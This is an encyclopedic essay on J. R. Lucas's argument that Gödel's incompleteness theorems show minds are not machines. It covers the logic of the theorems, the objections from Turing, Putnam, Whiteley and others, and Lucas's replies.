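# J. R. Lucas's Gödelian argument that minds are not machines

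## Gödel's theorems and the question Lucas took up

Lucas's Gödelian argument, in the philosophy of mind, uses a theorem of mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 to argue that human minds are not machines. The Oxford philosopher John Randolph Lucas (1929–2020) first presented it in 1959 and published it in the journal *Philosophy* in 1961 as "Minds, Machines and Gödel". He argues against mechanism, the thesis that some definite machine, working by fixed rules, could do everything a mind can do. The mechanist proposes a particular machine as a model of a mind. Gödel's theorem gives a sentence of arithmetic that the machine cannot prove if it is consistent, but Lucas claims that a mind can see that the sentence is true. If he is right, neither that machine nor any other the mechanist might propose is a complete model of the mind. The mathematician Roger Penrose developed his own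 version of the argument in two books, the first published in 1989. Most mathematical logicians now think Lucas's argument is wrong, according to Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, though they disagree about where the mistake lies.

### Formal systems and machines

A formal system S consists of axioms, which are its starting sentences, and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. Both must be explicit enough for a machine to check. A proof in S is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows by a rule from sentences earlier in the list. The last line of a proof is a theorem, and logicians write S ⊢ A for "A is a theorem of S". The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic. It has a few axioms about zero, the successor of a number (the next one up), addition and multiplication. It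 also has the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. Induction yields infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a machine can still tell whether a given sentence is one of them.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system is worthless, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the system proves every sentence of its language, including 0 = 1. A system is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can still prove falsehoods, and Gödel's theorem provides an example, given below.

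A Turing machine is the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, with finitely many rules and unlimited memory. Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, so Lucas needs a way to apply it to machines. Given a formal system, one can program a Turing machine to run through all finite lists of sentences, check each list, and print the last line whenever the list is a proof. The machine eventually prints every theorem of the system and nothing else. Conversely, any Turing machine that prints arithmetical sentences can be turned into a formal system. A list counts as a proof in this system if each line either carries the number of the step at which the machine printed it or follows by ordinary logic from earlier lines. To check such a proof, one runs the machine again for the stated number of steps. Everything the machine prints is a theorem of this system, so if the system is consistent,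 any sentence it cannot prove is one the machine will never print. Koellner (2018) attributes the appeal of anti-mechanist arguments to this correspondence and to the appearance that people outside a system can capture the truths it misses.

### The first theorem

According to the first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that there are sentences of its language that it neither proves nor disproves. This is the modern form of the theorem, which includes an improvement that the logician J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936.

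All the conditions are needed. The axioms must be effective, meaning that fixed rules determine what counts as an axiom. Otherwise one could take all the truths of arithmetic as axioms and have a complete system, though no machine could recognise its axioms. The system must also contain enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, a weak system with seven axioms, is sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. The arithmetic of addition alone is not enough, since it is complete. Finally, the system must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything and is therefore trivially complete.

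Gödel's method also produces a particular sentence that S leaves undecided. He began by assigning a number to each symbol and combining the numbers in a formula, or in a list of formulas, into a single number from which one can recover the original. Facts about proofs then become facts about numbers. For example, "x is the number of a proof of the formula with number y" is a relation between two numbers, as definite as "x is a multiple of y", though much longer to write out. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher at Columbia University, and James R. Newman, editor of the anthology *The World of Mathematics*, abbreviate it as Dem(x, y) in their popular book *Gödel's Proof* (1958). Checking a proof is mechanical, and S contains enough arithmetic to do it, so for any two particular numbers, S proves either that the relation holds or that it does not.

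The next step is to build a formula about its own number. Consider this formula, which has one free variable, y:

*No x is the number of a proof of the formula one gets by taking formula number y and putting the numeral for y in place of its variable.*

The formula has a number of its own, say n. Put the numeral for n in place of y, and the result is the Gödel sentence G:

*No x is the number of a proof of the formula one gets by taking formula number n and putting the numeral for n in place of its variable.*

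But the formula one gets by doing that is G itself. G therefore holds exactly when S contains no proof of G, and S is strong enough to prove this equivalence:

S ⊢ G ↔ "G is not provable in S"

Suppose now that S proves G. Then some number is the number of a proof of G. S settles whether any particular number is the number of a proof of G, so S also proves that G is provable, and by the equivalence it proves the negation of G. S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is true exactly when S does not prove it, G is true.

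To show that S is incomplete, one must also show that it does not prove the negation of G. Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency for this, but Rosser showed that consistency is enough if one uses a more complicated sentence. Lucas does not need this result, because he only wants a sentence that is true and that the machine cannot prove.

G is an ordinary mathematical statement about all whole numbers, and Krajewski notes that one can rewrite it as the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. Although S cannot prove G, adding G to S as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves it in one line. The larger system has a Gödel sentence of its own, and the same happens however often one repeats this step. A machine can write down a system's Gödel sentence if given the system's specification, a fact that Lucas's critics later emphasized.

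One could also add the negation of G to S as an axiom. If S is consistent, the extended system is also consistent, since S does not prove G, but it is unsound because the new axiom is false. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, describes such a system as "not actually inconsistent, but rather wrong".

### The second theorem

What the reasoning about G establishes is a conditional: if S is consistent, then G. That reasoning uses only elementary facts about numbers and finite lists, and so, given slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, one can carry it out inside S. Let Con(S) be the arithmetical sentence that says S is consistent. Nagel and Newman's version of it states that at least one formula has no proof in S, which comes to the same thing, because an inconsistent system proves every formula. Then

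S ⊢ Con(S) → G

If S also proved Con(S), it would prove G by modus ponens, but a consistent S does not prove G. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Detlefsen (1998) derives the second theorem in the same way in *Gödel's theorems*.

This does not make the consistency of arithmetic unknowable. Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove. *Gödel's Proof* compares the situation to trisecting an angle, which is impossible with a compass and unmarked straight-edge but possible if the straight-edge can be marked. Someone who doubts the principles Gentzen used will not accept his proof.

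For Lucas's purposes, the most important part of the two theorems is the conditional "if S is consistent, then G". Salmon (2001), in *The Limits of Human Mathematics*, stresses that a mind which follows Gödel's reasoning has proved only this conditional, which S also proves. Anyone who wants to assert G outright also needs a reason to believe that S is consistent.

### Turing's "mathematical objection"

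The idea that these results separate people from machines is nearly as old as the results. The logician Emil Post wrote in 1941 that a machine would never give a complete logic, because once it was built "we" could prove a theorem that it does not prove. But he also wrote in the same paper that this does not show that man is not a machine, only that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can. Krajewski, who recounts this, adds that Post's paper was not published until 1965, in an anthology, so the argument first appeared in print when Alan Turing presented a version of it in order to play it down.

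In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then went through the objections he expected, the third of which he called the mathematical objection. He mentioned Gödel's theorem but preferred a result of his own, because it is directly about machines. If a digital computer with unlimited memory is set to answer yes-or-no questions, there will be some that it answers wrongly or never answers. Turing's example is to describe a machine and ask whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. The computer must fail if the machine described is related to it in a certain fairly simple way.

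Turing's short answer was that people merely assert, without any sort of proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits, but he did not think this settled the matter. When a machine gives a definite answer to its critical question, we know the answer is wrong, and Turing allowed that this gives us a genuine feeling of superiority. But he pointed out that we often give wrong answers ourselves, and that each success is a "petty triumph" over one machine, so another machine may still be cleverer than we are.

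Lucas later said that he wrote his paper in the wake of Turing's. He answered Turing's remark about petty triumphs by saying that he needs to deal with only one machine at a time, since the mechanist has to name one. He used Gödel's theorem rather than Turing's, although Turing's is easier to prove. Looking back on the 1961 paper, Lucas (2003) explained that Turing's theorem shows only that there is something a computer cannot do, whereas Gödel's also shows that the unprovable sentence is true. He thought a concern for truth was characteristic of minds.

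### Nagel and Newman, and Putnam's review

Nagel and Newman (1956) explained the theorem to readers of *Scientific American* in *Gödel's Proof*, two years before their book of the same name. At the end of the book (pp. 100–102), they ask whether anyone could build a calculating machine to match the human brain in mathematical intelligence. The machines of their day had fixed directives built into them, which correspond to the fixed rules of a formal system. Gödel's theorem therefore implies that there are innumerable problems in elementary number theory that such a machine cannot answer, however ingenious or fast it is. Nagel and Newman say the brain appears to have a "structure of rules of operation" far more powerful than that of "currently conceived artificial machines".

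They qualify this heavily. They allow that the brain may have built-in limits too, and that there may be mathematical problems it cannot solve. They see no "immediate prospect" of robots replacing the human mind, which is a claim about the near future, and they call the mind more complex and subtle than any non-living machine "yet envisaged". They also warn against mystery-mongering and deny that the theorem rules out a physical and chemical explanation of human reason.

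These hedges don't fit the theorem well. It covers every machine that works by fixed rules, including machines nobody has yet imagined, so if it shows that the brain surpasses the computers of 1958, it should show the same for all later ones. In one sentence of the passage, they also write without hedging that the theorem means nobody has fully formalised the powers of the human mind and nobody can.

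In April 1960, Hilary Putnam, a philosopher and logician then at Princeton, published a review in *Philosophy of Science* criticizing the book's exposition and its conclusion about minds and machines (Putnam 1960). Nagel and Newman (1961), in *Putnam's Review of Gödel's Proof*, quote him as finding "an extremely serious misstatement" at the climax of the central chapter, and as saying that they never prove G unprovable. He called their conclusion about minds and machines a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple", arguing that a person who has proved only that G is true if the system is consistent has proved nothing the machine cannot prove.

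Nagel and Newman replied that Putnam was being dogmatic. According to Krajewski, they accused him of assuming that the machine could construct any proof of its own consistency that anyone might conceive. The objection has some merit, since Putnam had not shown that the machine could construct every such proof. But the machine was supposed to be the equal of a human mind, and on that supposition it can prove whatever the mind can. To refute the supposition, one would have to produce a consistency proof that the mind has and the machine lacks. Nagel and Newman only pointed out that such a proof might exist, which is not enough to support their unhedged sentence about what the theorem means.

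### Princeton and Oxford

Lucas had already had a version of this exchange in person by the time it appeared. Swinburne (2022) recounts in *John Lucas* that he went up to Oxford in 1947 and studied mathematics for his first examinations before changing to ancient history and philosophy. He heard of Gödel's theorem as an undergraduate, but Oxford did little mathematical logic after the war and he found the theorem hard to understand. In 1957 a fellowship took him to Princeton for a year, where he attended the courses of Alonzo Church, a founder of the theory of computability, and tried out his half-formed argument on the faculty and graduate students.

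Putnam was the hardest to convince. Lucas (2003) writes in *The Gödelian Argument* that Putnam objected, in a bar in Princeton, that one must know the system is consistent before one can know that its Gödel sentence is true. Putnam also told him that if he saw anything in the argument, he would have to become not just a theist but an Episcopalian. Lucas took some time to work out his replies. He tested the argument on colleagues in Cambridge and tried without success to write an account of Gödel's theorem that non-mathematicians could follow. On 30 October 1959 he read the paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society, before an audience he remembered as sceptical and puzzled. He was still thinking of further answers to Putnam while he prepared it for print.

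Lucas's published paper cites earlier discussions in its first footnotes, including Turing's and three pages by Nagel and Newman. Lucas reports there that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts but was reluctant to commit himself before seeing the whole argument set out and the objections answered. Nagel and Newman had credited the brain with more powerful rules than the machines of their time, but Lucas holds that no set of rules would be powerful enough. He writes that a machine is essentially a concrete instance of a formal system, so the theorem applies even to machines that nobody has designed yet, and we can never, "not even in principle, have a mechanical model of the mind".

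## The 1961 argument, step by step

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, states his central argument in the first few pages and spends most of the rest on objections. The argument has four steps:

1. A machine is a concrete formal system.
2. A machine that models a mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic.
3. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence.
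4. A mind can see that this sentence is true.

So the mind can do something the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of it.

### Machines as formal systems

Lucas defines a machine as an apparatus that performs operations according to a definite set of rules. It has finitely many parts, so it has finitely many types of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions. One can write the assumptions as axioms and the types of operation as rules of inference. A record of what the machine does is then a formal proof, and the sentences the machine can produce as true are theorems.

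This fits a machine that manipulates formulas. The circuits of an ordinary computer do not apply rules of inference to sentences of arithmetic, but Lucas's argument still applies, because the method described earlier for turning a machine into a formal system uses only what the machine prints.

Lucas also allows the machine to make random choices, for instance by counting how many radium atoms in a container have decayed in the past half-minute. The machine may choose only between permitted operations. It may add a random number to both sides of an equation, but not a different number to each side. This randomness doesn't help the mechanist, because a second machine with no randomness could work through every possible sequence of choices and print everything the first might print. If that whole list is consistent, a Gödel sentence is missing from it.

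The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that guesses. It would adopt an unproved sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as a provisional axiom and drop it if a contradiction turned up. Lucas replies that the machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence, which is false but leads to no contradiction. He adds that if definite rules govern the guessing, Gödel's method applies to the new system too.

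The second part of this reply overlooks a requirement of Gödel's theorem, which is that there be an effective list of theorems. In general, there is no effective way to list the sentences that a guessing machine will keep for good, since it might drop any of its guesses later. Lucas could still construct an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when the machine does not keep it for good. But to know that this sentence is true, he would have to know that the machine ends up keeping only truths, which is more than knowing it is consistent.

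### People and theorem-proving

Lucas's reason for the second step is that minds can state truths of arithmetic, so a model of a mind must be able to as well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1972) thought this a strange picture of people, writing in *Review of Freedom of the Will, by J. R. Lucas* that "Men do not sit around uttering theorems in a uniform vocabulary". They joke, make slips of the tongue, nod instead of speaking, and contradict themselves, sometimes on purpose.

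Lucas answered him at a conference on Turing in Brighton in 1990. If people are so unlike machines, he said, that counts against mechanism, and many philosophers have rejected it for that reason alone. But mechanists hold that a sufficiently complicated machine would behave in all these ways, and Lucas accepted this for the sake of argument. Some people can recognise basic truths of arithmetic and assert them when asked, so he argued that a machine representing such a person must do the same, whatever else it does. He asked whether anyone would believe that a machine represented a graduate if it could not pass O-level maths, a former English school exam for sixteen-year-olds.

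That deals with the variety of human talk, but the slips and contradictions are harder to handle. Gödel's theorem does not limit a system that proves contradictions, so Lucas has to separate the model's serious assertions from the rest of its output, and those assertions have to be consistent. Running correctly does not guarantee consistency, since a computer simulating a tired student can follow its program perfectly and still print that 7 × 8 = 54.

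Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, also complained that Lucas confuses the machine's basic operations with the level at which it is supposed to represent a mind. Lucas replied that a compiler, the program that translates a programming language into machine code, connects the levels exactly. But the student's sums are part of what the program produces, not a translation of the computer's instructions, so Lucas needs a separate argument that a model's assertions at that level would be consistent.

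### A slip about consistency

The third step is Gödel's first theorem, but Lucas makes a mistake in explaining it. He says that a consistent system proves only truths. Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent. By the second theorem it does not prove Con(PA), the sentence that says so, and one can therefore add the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom without causing a contradiction. Call the new system T:

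T = Peano arithmetic + not-Con(PA)

T is consistent, but its new axiom is false. T also proves that T is inconsistent, because it contains all of Peano arithmetic and any contradiction in Peano arithmetic would also be a contradiction in T.

Lucas knew that such systems exist, since he discusses one later in the paper. The slip is also easy to repair. He argues that S does not prove G because G would then be false, and he assumes that a consistent system proves nothing false. The proof given earlier does not need this false principle, because it shows that S would be inconsistent if it proved G.

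Consistency alone is therefore enough to make G true, so the argument works even against a machine that produces some falsehoods. For example, T's own Gödel sentence is true, although T proves its negation. In his 1990 lecture, Lucas explicitly required the system to be sound, which removes the error but is a stronger assumption than the argument needs.

### Seeing that the sentence is true

In the last step, Lucas says that any rational being could follow Gödel's argument and be convinced that the sentence is true. This requires a reason to think the machine is consistent, which he argues for separately.

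The philosopher Paul Benacerraf complained in 1967 that Lucas never makes clear in what sense he can "prove" things that a machine cannot. Lucas replied the next year in *Satan stultified*, later reprinted in the journal *Etica & Politica* (Lucas 2003), that he had taken care not to use the word in that way. He contrasts what is provable in the machine's system with what he can "produce as true". For a machine, he says, the two are the same, because even if it were programmed to go through the motions of informal reasoning, its conclusions would be theorems of some formal system. He does not define truth for minds, and he cites Alfred Tarski's result that any attempt to represent truth formally leads to a contradiction.

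David Coder objected in 1969 that few people can follow Gödel's theorem, so at most Lucas has shown that a few good mathematicians are not machines. Lucas (2003), in *Lucas against Mechanism*, answers that mechanism is a claim about every mind, so a single counterexample refutes it. This is logically correct. He adds that other people share the mathematicians' ability to accept new arguments without a rule, and are therefore not machines either. This is a further assumption, because Gödel's theorem gives no direct reason to believe it of someone who would never assert the Gödel sentence.

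### One machine at a time

Lucas compares the argument to a game. The mechanist goes first and names a definite machine. Lucas then points to something the machine cannot do and a mind can. The mechanist may change the machine, for instance by adding the missing Gödel sentence as an axiom, but the result is a different machine, and Lucas gets another turn. If the mechanist produced a machine that Lucas could find no fault with, mechanism would be established.

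The order of the words "every" and "some" is important here. Lucas claims:

*For every machine, there is some sentence that a mind can produce as true and that machine cannot.*

He does not claim:

*There is some sentence that a mind can produce as true and no machine can.*

The second claim is false, because for any given sentence one can build a machine that prints it. Lucas draws an analogy with numbers, where every number has a greater one but none is greater than all the others. In his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas says he can take on all machines "provided only they come one by one".

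Lucas calls his argument a schema, or recipe, for disproving whatever version of mechanism someone proposes. He has no single proof that covers all machines at once. The schema has a "hard negative argument" against the proposed machine, and he thinks the mechanist must accept this argument. It also has a "hand-waving positive argument" that some similar reply will always be available. Martin and Engleman (1990), in *The Mind's I Has Two Eyes*, put the first part in the first person. If I am a machine, someone could in principle hand me the consistent formal system that represents me. I could then prove a Gödel sentence that the system cannot generate, so it does not represent me.

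The game tests a definite proposal well. Benacerraf's mechanist declines to name a machine because the game does not directly test one that nobody can name.

### Turing's petty triumph

Lucas accepts Turing's point that each "petty triumph" is over one machine only, but he says the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. The sentence that defeats the machine may be "niggling", but if the mind can produce it and the machine cannot, they are not the same. It doesn't matter that some other machine could produce it, because the mechanist did not claim that the mind was that machine.

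He made the same distinction against the statistician I. J. Good, who had described the contest as a game of one-upmanship. Lucas (2003), in *Human and Machine Logic*, says that such a game would end in a draw, because the human can always beat a given machine and the mechanist can always produce another. His own is a matching game, in which the mechanist says that a particular machine equals a particular person and Lucas shows that it does not. He concludes that minds are "Not effortlessly superior, but incontrovertibly unequal".

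This is a good answer to the remark about petty triumphs, since one difference is enough to show that two things are not the same. But Lucas assumes that the mind beats each machine. Turing also objected that people assert without proof that the human intellect has no such limits, and the distinction between "different" and "better" doesn't answer that objection.

### Whiteley's sentence

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: A Reply to Mr Lucas*, did not defend mechanism, but he did not believe that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter. He offered a sentence of his own, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* discusses:

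*Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula.*

The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" would be false if Lucas could consistently assert it. If he cannot, it is true, and everyone else can say so. So there seems to be a truth that Lucas cannot assert without inconsistency, just as there is a truth that a consistent machine cannot prove.

Lucas's distinction provides part of an answer. He never claimed that minds have no limits, and in a 1996 lecture he complained about critics who set out to show that minds have limits, which he had already acknowledged. A machine can print Whiteley's sentence without contradicting itself, so if Lucas cannot assert it, that is another difference between him and the machine.

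But Whiteley's example also makes it easier to believe that a person could be unable to produce a particular truth. If Lucas is a machine, his own Gödel sentence is such a truth for him. He cannot reply that he and the machine are different, because that would assume what he is trying to prove. He has to show that he can see the truth of the Gödel sentence of the machine he is alleged to be.

Lucas could also say that the two sentences are different in kind. A Gödel sentence is about numbers and means the same thing whoever asserts it, whereas Whiteley's is about what Lucas can consistently assert and may be defective in the way that "This sentence is false" is. One could replace Whiteley's sentence with an arithmetical one if there were an arithmetical description of everything Lucas can assert. There would be such a description if Lucas were a machine, but whether he is one is the point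 in dispute. So Whiteley does not refute Lucas, though he does show that the mind's supposed advantage needs an argument. Hofstadter later took Whiteley's side, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin and Engleman defended Lucas against him.

### Artificial minds

Lucas thought we would one day be able to build machines to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines might be much better than people in nearly every respect. He denied only that one machine could simulate all mind-like behaviour.

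Lucas went further in answering another suggestion of Turing's, that machines might behave quite differently once they were complicated enough. Turing had compared minds to a nuclear pile, in which little happens below a critical size and a great deal above it. Lucas allows that a very complicated artefact might stop being predictable even in principle and "begin to have a mind of its own". But he says it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", and we would have found a way of bringing minds into the world other than having children. In his reply to Coder, Lucas says the same of an apparent machine of wires, wheels and valves that could reason cogently but not mechanically.

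This can look like a trick with words, because if Lucas withdraws the name "machine" from any artefact that turns out to have a mind, no artefact could ever count against him. When discussing self-consciousness, he himself says that his thesis is becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery". He argues that a machine can take its own performance into account only by acquiring a new part and so becoming a different machine, whereas a conscious being can reflect on itself and remain the same being.

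Lucas defines a machine without mentioning minds. The whole machine must be understandable in terms of its parts, and what each part does must either follow from its initial state and construction or be a random choice from a fixed set of operations. Given this definition, the claim that no machine can match a mind is substantive. When Lucas says that anything that answers its own Gödel question correctly is not a Turing machine, he restates the third step of the argument, at least for consistent systems.

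The definition also makes his concession narrower than it sounds. A digital computer with a longer program is still a machine in this sense, so complexity alone would never turn one into a mind. Its parts would have to do something that no Turing machine could imitate, or the whole would have to behave in ways that did not follow from the parts. Lucas quotes the computer scientist Thomas Breuel as saying that no known physical process could be used to build a device computationally more powerful than a Turing machine. If Lucas is right about minds, and minds depend on brains, then something in the brain must either be an exception to Breuel's statement or be impossible to explain in terms of its parts. His thesis is therefore not true by definition, and it has consequences for brain science that Gödel's theorem cannot establish.

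By 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This does not by itself refute Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people at most things. His claim about an AI system concerns only the Gödel sentence of the formal system that represents it, so proving a different theorem, however difficult, does not refute the claim. Asserting the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic does not refute it either, unless Peano arithmetic is that formal system. AI systems run on digital computers, so they are still machines by his definition.

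### *The Freedom of the Will*

The argument began as an objection to materialism. In an interview, Simply Charly's *A Strange Piece of Work*, Lucas recalls hearing a schoolfellow read out an extremely materialist essay. He objected that if the view were true, there would be no room for truth or rational conviction. If he came to believe it, that would be because his friend had manipulated his nervous system, not because the arguments were good. As an undergraduate he used a similar objection against Marxism and Freudianism, but he had trouble making it watertight because it depends on applying a theory to itself, which Gödel had found a rigorous way to do. Lucas wanted an argument that a hard-nosed sceptic could not deny without self-contradiction.

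Lucas placed the argument in a broader context in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970), which includes an appendix on earlier versions of the objection to materialism. According to Swinburne, the book opens by attacking compatibilism, the view that a person can act freely even if prior causes fully determine the action. Many philosophers then held that freedom is just the absence of constraint, such as threats or a compulsion like kleptomania. Lucas argues that this is not the sense of freedom that matters for responsibility. Determinism would leave people without "any real say in the course of events", because everything they did would depend on factors outside their control.

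The rest of the book argues that human actions are not normally predetermined. A small part of it appeals to quantum theory. The Gödelian argument has two stages. Lucas first tries to show that physical determinism implies that a formal system models the mind. If a physical determinist is right, he says, a person has a definite finite number of beliefs, which one can treat as axioms, and the types of inference the person draws are the rules. The person's reasoning is then a proof in that system. Lucas then uses Gödel's theorem to argue that no such system can exist.

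Swinburne finds gaps in the first stage. Lucas does not explain in detail how to get from a physical account of a person to a formal system with a precise syntax. A system that describes someone's beliefs would also have to show when that person will act on them. More generally, physical laws might fix everything a person does even if there were no effective way to calculate it, in which case determinism would be true but mechanism false.

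Swinburne describes Lucas as claiming that Gödel's theorem shows that humans have free will. Lucas often states his aim more modestly. At the end of the 1961 paper, he says that many arguments against human freedom remain, but that the argument from mechanism, perhaps the most compelling of them, "has lost its power". In 1996 he said that his argument had so far done no more than "defeat the defeaters". Even if the argument succeeds, it removes one reason for denying free will, and anyone who wants to show that people are free still has to give a reason to think so.

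## Whether the mind can know that the machine is consistent

Lucas can assert G outright only if he knows that S is consistent. Proving the conditional Con(S) → G is not enough, because S proves it too. Putnam had made this objection in Princeton, and Hartley Rogers made it in a mimeographed text of 1957. Lucas quotes Rogers as saying that the argument fails unless something about human beings lets a person "assert his own consistency while still remaining consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency, so if people can't establish theirs either, Lucas has not found a difference between minds and machines.

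### Putnam's distinction

Putnam separated two claims that are easy to confuse:

*I can see that if S is consistent, then G is true.*

*If S is consistent, then I can see that G is true.*

Anyone who has followed Gödel's proof can see that if the machine's formal system S is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true. Lucas needs a different claim, that if S is consistent, he can see that G is true. He could then do something that S cannot, because a consistent S cannot prove G. But the second claim does not follow from the first. Someone holding a sealed letter can see that if the letter offers her a job, she has a job offer. It doesn't follow that if the letter offers her a job, she can see that she has an offer.

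At a discussion at MIT in October 1967, Putnam set out Lucas's argument in five lines and objected to the step from "if the formal system S is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true" to "G is true". Lucas granted that the attack was strong and answered by putting the argument in the first person. If he supposes that S represents him, he must suppose that S is consistent, and under that supposition he can follow Gödel's proof to G. Lucas cannot say of himself, as somebody else can, "S is consistent, but Lucas cannot see that G is true", because by saying that S is consistent he would give himself the missing premise.

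Lucas is right that he can't sensibly say it, but it could still be true. Nobody can sensibly say "It is raining and I don't know that it is", yet that is often true of people. Deriving G from the supposition that S is consistent also doesn't amount to seeing that G is true, and S can derive G from that supposition too.

### An example with Goldbach's conjecture

Let S be Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom, Goldbach's conjecture.

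Suppose the conjecture is false. Then some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Checking every pair of smaller primes confirms this, and Peano arithmetic can carry out any such calculation, so it disproves the conjecture. Since S has the conjecture as an axiom, S is inconsistent.

Now suppose the conjecture is true. Given that Peano arithmetic is sound, all the axioms of S are true, so S is consistent. Therefore:

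S is consistent ↔ Goldbach's conjecture is true

The Gödel sentence of S is true exactly when S is consistent, so it is true exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is. Anyone who could see that this sentence is true could settle the conjecture in a few more lines. We can use Gödel's method to write the sentence down, but the method doesn't help us decide whether the sentence is true.

Mathematicians have tried to prove Goldbach's conjecture since 1742. According to the Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement in September 2026, in which each of the two numbers only needs to have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, rather than be prime. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), posted on 4 December, still treats the original as a conjecture. If someone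 proves it, any other open statement of the form "every number has property P" can replace it, as long as a computer can check P for each number.

Lucas could say that S is obviously not him, because S proves Goldbach's conjecture and he cannot. But this difference would not refute the mechanist's claim that some machine can do everything a mind can, because a machine that can do more still fits that claim.

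### Mistakes and inconsistent machines

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Such a machine would prove its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not use that sentence to show that he differs from the machine. People do contradict themselves, but Lucas replies that our contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that we withdraw one side of a contradiction when we notice it.

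This is a plausible description of people, but Lucas is now counting only what a person would stand by after correction, and the mechanist can ask to judge a self-correcting machine the same way. Lucas says that such a machine would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. The theorem does apply to the list of everything the machine ever prints, but that list includes its mistakes and may be inconsistent. The sentences it never withdraws may be consistent, but, as with Rogers's guessing machine, there is in general no effective way to list them. Krajewski quotes a similar remark from 1995, in which Putnam says that programs that revise their earlier answers "are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies".

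Lucas next replies that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people are selective. We say that a person who will assert anything has "lost his mind". But a machine might run for a very long time before it reached a contradiction, and until then its output could look as selective as a person's.

A machine could also have a rule for dealing with contradictions. Lucas considers a machine that compares the proofs of p and not-p and rejects the longer one. He objects that such a machine would accept or reject the same form of argument depending on the result, which in a person we call special pleading.

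That is a reasonable complaint, but a rule of this kind also creates a problem for Lucas. Suppose a machine goes through all the proofs of a system in a fixed order and accepts a proved sentence only if no proof of its negation has come earlier. If the system is consistent, the rule never rejects anything, and the machine accepts exactly the system's theorems. Peano arithmetic can prove that this machine never accepts both a sentence and its negation, because whichever proof comes first excludes the other. The second theorem still holds, since it concerns a different sentence, the one expressing the consistency of the system without the rule. So whether a machine can prove its own consistency depends on how it describes itself.

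### Asserting one's own consistency

Lucas holds that a mind may properly assert its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof inside the system, but he sees no objection to going outside the system and arguing informally. He thinks conscious beings are capable of this kind of self-reflection and machines are not. He adds that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all, and that we can decide to be consistent by resolving to remove any contradiction we find. In 1968 he called this "an act of faith".

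But resolving to remove contradictions does not guarantee that none remain. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, did not want to contradict himself, but Bertrand Russell still found a contradiction in his system. Needing to assume something in order to think is a reason to assume it, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

Lucas answers that a person with good reasons can claim to know something while admitting that he might be wrong. This is true of knowledge in general, but suppose that Lucas is a machine with formal system S, and that his informal reasoning leads him to assert Con(S). S then proves its own consistency, so both S and Lucas are inconsistent. Lucas points out that this does not follow for a mind that is not a machine. His reply shows that someone who already rejects mechanism can claim to know that he is consistent without contradicting himself,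 but it gives someone who is still undecided about mechanism no reason to believe the claim.

Putnam raised a related difficulty in his review of a later book by Penrose. The statement that mathematicians' methods do not lead to contradictions is an everyday one, while Con(S) is a very complicated arithmetical sentence about one particular formalisation. Lucas denied confusing the two and said that they are connected, since otherwise we would not use the word "consistent" for both. They are, but to infer Con(S) from the everyday statement, he needs to know that S proves only things that follow from what he accepts. Without knowing this, someone can be entirely confident of his own consistency and have no idea whether Con(S) is true.

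When critics ask who says humans can know that arithmetic is consistent, Lucas replies, "Well, Gentzen for a start". Gentzen's proof gives good reason to deny that a mathematician who accepts it is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. But the mechanist can propose a machine that has Gentzen's form of induction among its axioms, and his proof does not establish that this stronger system is consistent. Lucas himself says there is no general recipe for proving consistency.

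An inconsistency might also be so deeply hidden that nobody lives long enough to find it. In 1961 Lucas allowed that arithmetic could turn out to be inconsistent, as naive set theory did. We would then look for a better formulation, and if no consistent one existed we would have to abandon "the whole of thought". In 1990 he admitted that against deeply inconsistent machines "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing", and he used a different argument. Mechanists rest their case on science and rational argument. If they can save mechanism only by saying that all minds are ultimately inconsistent, he says, they can no longer make a rational case for it.

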